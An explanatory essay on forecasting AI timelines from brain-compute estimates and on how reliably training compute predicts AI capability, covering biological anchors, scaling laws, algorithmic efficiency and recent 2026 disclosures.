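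According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted that machines would match human intelligence in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it slightly early, but they did not match human intelligence.

By 1998 Moravec had raised his figure to 10¹⁴ and was asking when that much computing would be cheap. He argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, or less than $900 in 1997 money.

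The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic about prices. In 2001 he forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2023, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The gaming card reached about one two-hundredth of that speed. He also expected a $1,000 computer to have ten billion times the power of a human brain by 2049. Yudkowsky found this forecast odd, because machines as able as people would have been designing the chips long before then, and he saw no reason for the trend to continue unchanged.

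AI Impacts considered price as well as speed. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) compares the cost of hardware with a wage of about $100 an hour. A machine that ran day and night for three years could cost $2.6 million without costing more per hour than a person. Given the uncertainty in brain speed, hardware prices and the rate of improvement, the estimated arrival of human-level hardware at this price ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. AI Impacts gave a 30 per cent chance that such hardware already existed. Since human-level AI did not, this was some evidence against the idea that hardware mattered most.

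Today's machines far exceed these targets. Nvidia's B200 chip, announced in 2024, performs more than 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision common in AI work, so about 45 of them reach Bostrom's upper estimate for a brain. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the public rankings in 2025, scored 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a test that demands much higher precision. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI connected 100,000 chips of an earlier Nvidia model, with a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a thousand times Bostrom's upper estimate.

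### Simulations the size of a brain

Most of these computers were doing other work, such as modelling nuclear weapons, which may explain why they showed no intelligence. But some researchers did use large machines to imitate brains.

In 2012 a team at IBM simulated 530 billion simple neurons with more than 100 trillion synapses on the supercomputer Sequoia. The network had several times as many neurons as a human brain and about as many synapses as low estimates for the brain. It ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. The team modeled the connections between regions on those in a macaque monkey's brain, but the network could not do anything that a macaque can do.

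In 2024 Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues, many of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, described another simulation that matches the brain's neuron count, with up to 86 billion neurons running on 14,012 graphics chips. They used brain scans to set the connections between regions, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled the scans. It reproduced the slow changes in blood oxygen that a scanner detects in a resting person and some of the response to a visual task, but it couldn't hold a conversation or plan a journey.

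These teams were studying brain activity, not trying to build a thinking machine, so it would be unfair to call the simulations failures. The simulated neurons were also much simpler than real ones, and someone who thinks the missing detail is essential can say the networks weren't really equivalent to a brain. A simpler explanation for their lack of intelligence is that nobody had trained them. A person's abilities depend on the strengths of particular synapses, which years of experience have adjusted and no scan can measure. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, several hundred times fewer than the brain has synapses, yet it could write passable essays because OpenAI had trained it on a vast amount of text.

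### From running a mind to training one

If learning makes the difference, a forecaster should estimate how much computing it takes to train an intelligent machine as well as to run one. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A computer running at Bostrom's lower figure for the brain would have needed about a century to do that, and one running at his higher figure about five weeks. The supercomputer of 2005 could have run an already trained model like GPT-3, but could not have trained one in any useful time.

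Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated training costs. She worked at Open Philanthropy, which used such forecasts to guide its spending. *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, put its funds at $20 billion. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked when some project could afford the computing needed to train a single model that could have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

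Nobody knows how much computing that would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. The smallest is one human lifetime. A brain working at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low, partly because machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts and partly because developers were already approaching such totals without transformative results. Her median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest anchor is all evolution since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, which gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

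Three more anchors start with a neural network about as powerful as a brain and ask how much data it would need. Cotra's formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. Cotra put this at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α come from experiments with smaller networks and determine how many training examples a model of that size needs. She used an α of about 0.8, so doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as many examples.

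H, the "effective horizon length", is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A mistake in predicting the next word of a sentence shows up at once, while a bad business strategy may take years to show. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty, since H multiplies the whole estimate of training computation. Her sixth anchor, the genome anchor, also uses a long horizon, but assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

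Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explanation of the report by a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives her medians and the weight she put on each anchor:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
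| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were much too low.

These totals assume the training methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra added three trends. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's economy.

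A rough calculation from these assumptions gives a date near the middle of the century. Each year, falling prices multiply the computing a project can buy by 1.3, better algorithms multiply its effectiveness by another 1.3, and growing budgets multiply the amount bought by 1.4. Together they multiply effective computing by about 2.5 a year. GPT-3 used around 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range is around 10³⁵, which is 10¹² times as much. At that rate the increase takes 31 years, or until 2051 if counted from 2020. The calculation leaves out the burst of spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she placed on later growth.

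Her full model spreads probability over all the anchors and gives about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. She chose the round number 2050 as her median to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also published conservative and aggressive versions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance for 2036 as 2 per cent in the conservative version, 18 per cent in her best guess and 45 per cent in the aggressive version.

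Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. Her main reason was a change in what she counted as transformative AI, rather than a new measurement of the brain or of computers. She had decided that AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough, since it could speed up everything that followed, and that this was an easier target than AI able to do nearly all remote work.

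### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts cannot work, however careful they are. He argues this through imaginary conversations with Moravec, Kurzweil, Open Philanthropy and others. In his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls, and AI arrives when the falling requirement meets the rising supply. Forecasters have a graph of only the first factor. For the computing power a mind requires, the brain provides one data point, and evolution found its design by methods quite unlike an engineer's.

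Yudkowsky says that brains and computers use computation too differently for a comparison of the amounts to mean anything. He illustrates this with electricity, since nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison as well.

The analogy goes a little too far, because developers have found that models of a given kind improve fairly predictably with more training compute, which forecasters can use. But the analogy is a fair criticism of the anchors. The improvement curve doesn't show where human-level ability lies, and neither a child's upbringing nor the number of nematodes in the sea can show it.

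Yudkowsky also objects to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a task every two or three years. If that had held since 2006, someone using only the methods of 2006 should be able to match any AI system of 2021 with around fifty times the computing power. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers and had no standard way to turn a great deal of extra computing into better results. Some discoveries make a task possible for the first time, and a steady fall in the computing it needs doesn't describe them well.

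Yudkowsky also mocked the date in Cotra's 2020 report, which was 2050. He cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule credited to the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years ahead.

Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky replied that the thirty-year pattern is loose and that his own median forecast was forty years away. He also thought Moravec's record was better than Yudkowsky suggested. In 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was far off, if they had considered it at all. If it arrives in the 2020s or 2030s, Moravec's forecast of 2010 will have been much closer than that view.

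The main defence of the report is that it gives a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Training an enormous network by brute force is one way to build such an AI, so by the time someone can afford to do that, somebody will have built one, by that method or a cheaper one. A new method would bring the date forward without making the calculation worthless. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if brute force works at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

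Later developments have counted against that suspicion, although today's models are not a clear test of it because they also depend on reinforcement learning and other additions. His imaginary opponents also pointed out an inconsistency. If the report's figures gave no information about the date, he could not use them to say that 2050 was too late. He conceded that they were partly right, and said that the method was uninformative but that he had separate reasons for expecting AI sooner.

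### The input that moved the date

By early 2026 a median of 2050 looked late to most people who followed the subject. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander examined Cotra's inputs to find out why, using John Crox's comparison of earlier assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Cotra had estimated fairly accurately how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would become cheaper. She had not allowed for longer training runs, which added somewhat to the total. Her big error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure was about 200 per cent, a tripling.

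Making that one correction to the rough calculation above raises growth from 2.5 to 5.6 times a year. Growing by twelve powers of ten then takes 16 years instead of 31, which moves the date from 2051 to 2036. Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical computing, 3.6 times a year, was also higher than Cotra's long-run rates. Combined with the tripling from algorithms, it gives growth of 10.7 times a year and a wait of less than 12 years.

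Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model that included the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox made the correction properly in Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's numbers, and it gave 2030.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had studied least. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score in recognising photographs had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress than that, because large groups of researchers had been competing to improve those scores and nobody could yet practise on a transformative model. The source was a larger problem than this adjustment, since the rough calculation still gives 2044 with the 16-month figure. Later research found much faster progress on difficult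 tasks than on easy ones, and recognising photographs had become easy. Some readers of her 2022 update had already asked whether the true halving time was closer to one year.

Alexander concludes that the method mostly worked but that one bad number spoiled the result. He points out that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, since keeping only the most plausible one would have given nearly the same date. This is partly because the extreme anchors balance each other. The choice also matters less when effective compute grows faster. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by five powers of ten, a gap that takes 13 years to cross with growth of 2.5 times a year but only five with growth of 10.7 times.

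His critics answered that averaging the anchors cancels their errors only if each has some connection to the truth, and that nobody has shown such a connection for the computing done by ancient worms. They also argued that AI progress had sped up after 2024 partly because developers let models reason for longer before answering, a change that Cotra's model did not include but that Yudkowsky's warning about new methods had covered. Alexander considers this change too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind.

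David Schneider-Joseph raised a further problem, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the machine learning of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although algorithms changed enormously over the period. The estimate therefore contained almost no information about the state of AI in 2020, which it was meant to describe.

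This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the anchors, and it supports Yudkowsky's claim that the missing graph was the one for knowledge.

The corrected forecast's date of 2030 agrees with other recent forecasts, but no one can check it yet because transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, has not arrived. A few people still defend a date in the 2040s for an economic change as large as that definition requires.

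### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the hardware forecasters were broadly right. They predicted that machines would match the brain's speed early in this century and that competence would follow. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018, and by 2026 general-purpose models were writing software and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A delay of ten or twenty years is a modest error for a 1990s forecast about a technology that nobody knew how to build.

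The delay also has a plausible explanation. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs improve when researchers get faster machines. In his examples from robot vision, a million instructions per second were enough to follow a white line, a hundred million to follow a road, and ten billion to find objects in clutter. Epoch AI makes a similar point about neural networks, many of which researchers designed decades before they had enough computing power to make them competitive.

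On the other reading, people could learn very little from the dates. In 2005, someone who knew the speed of every computer and accepted Moravec's figure for the brain still could not have told whether human-level AI was one year away or forty. Bostrom's forecast for software was wrong about both the date and the method. He expected engineers to borrow the brain's learning rules, and he doubted backpropagation, the standard way to adjust a network's weights, because it seemed to work badly in networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks millions of times larger.

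Bostrom did not foresee that method, but it worked in large part because computing was cheap. The record is good evidence that growth in computing power makes AI more capable, and it supports a rough expectation of progress within decades. It is much weaker evidence that this progress should be expected when computers match the brain's speed. If Moravec had put the brain at 10¹² or 10¹⁶ operations a second, the history of AI would fit his forecast about as well.

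### Forecasts that no longer start from the brain

In February 2026 Alexander wrote that forecasts for human-level AI usually ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates came mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. Some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again.

Many of these forecasts start from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and few depend on the brain's speed. METR, which tests AI systems, publishes measurements of task length, and Alexander reported that the best models were then close to completing tasks that take a person a day. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months.

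The arithmetic is the same as Bostrom's. Going from a working day of 8 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes between four and five doublings. In 2025 METR found that task length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the increase would take a little over two and a half years. If the doubling time were four months, it would take about a year and a half.

Counting doublings of task length has a clear advantage over counting doublings of speed, because task length measures competence. The method still requires a target, and the AI Futures Project's target is a guess. Tasks that suit a test, with a definite beginning and a scorable result, may also be easier for a machine than a month of ordinary work.

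Forecasting superintelligence also requires an estimate of how soon it would follow human-level AI. Bostrom expected it to follow soon, because machines could help design their successors and could copy skills from one another without repeating the training. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be less than one year, a 50 per cent chance of less than four years and a 75 per cent chance of less than ten.

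## How much capability a given amount of computing buys

Cotra's dates were too late mainly because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed. Each improvement changes what a given amount of computing can do, so no fixed rate converts FLOP into ability. Within a single training method, though, the rate is very steady, which is the best reason to treat computing power as a guide to AI's abilities.

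### The scaling law

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. A short formula fitted their pretraining loss closely:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" will continue.

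Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. They measured loss as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 is about what a model would get if seven tokens were equally likely at every step.

N and D also determine the training compute, which is roughly 6 × N × D. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The formula then gives the loss for any planned training run:

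| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 |

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text. They trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more text. Chinchilla predicted text better and answered 67.5 per cent of the questions on a broad academic test, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent. By the formula, a model trained with about a quarter of Chinchilla's compute, divided between size and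 text in the same proportions, would have matched Gopher. So even two models of the same general kind can perform quite differently after training with the same number of operations.

The last two rows show diminishing returns. Before rounding, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and found different constants but the same pattern of steady, shrinking gains.

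OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used this regularity to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This result is the strongest case for compute as a predictor, because it shows that a developer who sticks to one method can estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it.

The model's abilities at that loss are much harder to foresee. On OpenAI's own test data, which differ from DeepMind's, the model behind the first ChatGPT had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. A forecaster can therefore use the scaling law to predict a model's loss from its compute, but has to test the model to find out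 what it can do.

### The bitter lesson

The scaling law concerns one kind of system. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing had ended up far more effective than methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem.

One of Sutton's examples was chess, where many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game and were dismayed when a program relying on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. Similarly, in speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought the researchers' mistake was natural, because they usually work with the computers available at the time, and adding human knowledge helps on those computers. But the price of computing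 keeps falling, and within a few years a simpler method that can use more computing performs better. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity was still needed, but in a different place. Someone had to think of building into a network the fact that a cat looks much the same in any part of a photograph. Brooks is right, and this matters for a threshold because people have to discover the methods that can make use of more computing. Sutton's history is good evidence about which methods win as computing gets cheaper, but it doesn't give the amount of computing any ability needs, and that amount can fall a long way.

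### New software on an old computer

Chess is also the clearest example of such a fall. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke found that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would play at Deep Blue's level on a 100-megahertz 486 personal computer from 1994. Such a machine carried out about 70 million instructions a second, whereas Moravec had estimated that Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 trillion.

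Much of that gap reflects Deep Blue's reliance on brute force. Comparing modern programs with older ones more generally, Hippke estimated that software had brought about a hundredfold gain, equal to ten years of progress in hardware. Three years before Deep Blue's victory, people already owned 486 computers that could have played at the champion's level with modern software, but they could not have discovered this by measuring the computers' speed.

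Chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines than older types do, so not every software improvement carries over to old hardware. Finding the improvements also took a great deal of computing, so a program that runs on very little may have taken an enormous amount to develop. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games, and by 2018 these tests had used more than a thousand years of processor time.

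### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure in AI models because developers improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time. To separate the two, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began with models that differ only in scale. They had a single capability score for each of 179 models, combined from many tests, and modelled it as

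C = k × ln F + b

where C is the score, F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. Meta's Llama models come in families trained by one recipe at several sizes. Within a family b is constant, so the slope of the scores against compute gives k. The average over three families was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score.

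For the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold figure rests on little evidence. Each family had only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family's slope is used. Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because extra compute seems to raise scores less in that family, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The full range of estimates was from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

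Other estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given pretraining loss had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year and about 22,000-fold in all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the same period from individual inventions and could account for a gain of 2.1-fold a year. These estimates are lower than the sixfold figure partly because they cover only pretraining up to 2023, while the capability score covers finished models and so includes improvements made after pretraining.

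### What happens to 10²⁶

Suppose that today a model with some particular ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If methods improve sixfold a year, then three years later the same ability takes

10²⁶ ÷ 6³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is only about half as much again as GPT-3 used in 2020. At full speed, the original run would occupy about ten thousand A100 chips for a year, and the later one fewer than fifty. The other estimates give slower or faster declines:

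| Gain per year | Source of the estimate | Needed after one year | Needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.8-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

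Even at the lowest estimated rate, a computing threshold chosen to mark some level of ability is off by a factor of nine after three years. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly eighty by then, so nobody can simply correct the threshold on a schedule.

Forecasters often account for this drift by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. In the sixfold case, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP three years from now would be equivalent to 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at today's efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the physical compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With a sixfold annual gain in efficiency as well, effective compute would grow about 25-fold a year. Better methods would account for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* gives methods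 a somewhat larger share, perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress.

Effective compute is a convenient unit for forecasts, but no one can measure it from the hardware alone. Calculating it also requires knowing how much the methods have improved, which researchers learn by testing what models can do.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Another problem with multiplying compute by efficiency is that it assumes a better method helps training runs of all sizes equally, when many methods help big runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In his invented figures, the design saves about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

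To look for real cases, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model and replaced its components, one at a time, with older versions. Most of the modern components each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a measured gain of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. After allowing for improvements they had not tested themselves, such as better data, they could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale, far below the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

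They then compared two whole designs at several sizes. An LSTM, the standard network for language until about 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can look back directly at every earlier token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending both curves to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of 2023, gave a ratio in the hundreds. Adding Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training text, along with the smaller improvements, brought the total reduction in compute to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the rebalancing accounted for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale.

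The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 rests on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite conclusion about scale, finding that the exponents in the scaling law had hardly changed over the years. But that analysis relied on published models, and the later ones also used more compute. A controlled comparison can better separate the effect of date from the effect of scale. Gundlach and colleagues are probably right that the advantage grows with scale, but how large it had become by 2023 is much less certain.

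There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress, because correct measurements can differ depending on the model used for comparison. In one thought experiment, a series of mixture-of-experts models is trained by an unchanged method, each with more compute than the last. The series would seem to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year compared with an LSTM, but it would always be twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer and so show no progress against it.

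The drop from 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²³ then probably overstates the gains for developers who stay small. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for effects of scale, so they assumed there were none, and they estimated their rate from leading models whose training runs kept growing. A small developer three years from now will have the new methods but may lack the computing power to benefit fully from them.

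### What a count of pretraining operations misses

The scaling law covers only pretraining, so reinforcement learning may later make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, GPT-4o scores 127, while o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scores 142.5. o3 has almost the same loss and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than the other three, 0.876, but scores only 137, below both o1 and o3.

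Developers had a financial reason to shift their effort away from pretraining. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that growth. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI instead gave GPT-5 less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes the same shift over a longer period. Pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress between them came from other stages of training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

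The change of emphasis may have sped up progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until that September, so the change of emphasis may not fully explain the faster progress.

Adding the operations used for reinforcement learning to the total closes part of this gap, but the total still isn't a good guide to ability, because a FLOP used to practise solutions and one used to predict web pages don't have the same effect on ability. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved ability as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, though these models also cost substantially more to run.

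A count of training computation also omits the computation needed to run the model. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it generates. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with a chain of thought of 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁶, two hundred times as much. Both amounts are negligible beside training, since it would take five billion of the longer answers to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

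Yet the extra operations can decide whether the model succeeds. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, that its attempts are independent, and that a program can check the results. In fifty attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

Testers constantly find that a model can go from hopeless to fairly reliable without further training when it is given more compute to run. The UK's AI Security Institute normally limits how much compute an AI agent may use in a test, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes both how capable the agents appear and how fast the field seems to be moving. A given number of training operations therefore corresponds to a range of abilities, and where a model falls in that range depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend on running it.

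### The Claude models of 2026

The most striking evidence that a given amount of computing now yields more capability is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models, some of them at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan, who published the figure on 4 December, wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

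As backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, and in many cases the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, noted that Anthropic's largest may well have used more. Nesov had estimated from hardware and prices that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, but now thinks that several of them came in under 10²⁶. If a close observer can be wrong by a factor of three or more, outsiders can't reliably tell which side of a threshold a model falls on without the developer's records.

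Kaplan's two remarks are consistent because they refer to different quantities. Compute can be important even if the best models aren't the ones trained with the most of it. The figure below 10²⁶ is the compute used to train one model. The compute that matters so much for research is everything a company's computers do, and a large part of that is experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a minority of it went on the final training of models it released.

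Experiments are how companies find better methods, and gains that appear only at large scale need large experiments to find them. A promising design may look no better than the old one in a cheap trial. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the process, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

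Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 per cent, because the researchers have more ideas than they have the compute to test.

Total compute can drive progress even when you can infer very little about a model from its own training compute. For example, a company could train every model it releases with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but quadruple its computing for experiments each year. If its labour stayed the same and new ideas didn't become harder to find, the pace of its software progress would rise by a factor of about 1.9 each year. Its models' abilities would be strongly related to its total computing, even though models with very different abilities would have the same training compute.

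It is less clear how much of recent progress to credit to research compute. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration at the company to AI itself. He argues that a company has good reason to buy more computing for its researchers when they become more productive, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At OpenAI, Pachocki attributes most of the sharp improvement in pretraining in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

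### If computing stopped growing

The hardest case for a compute threshold is one in which AI systems improve their own methods on a fixed stock of computers. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion, and whether it can happen depends on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. The same computers can then run more than twice as much AI research, so the next improvement comes sooner. If r is below 1, each round yields less than the one before and progress slows.

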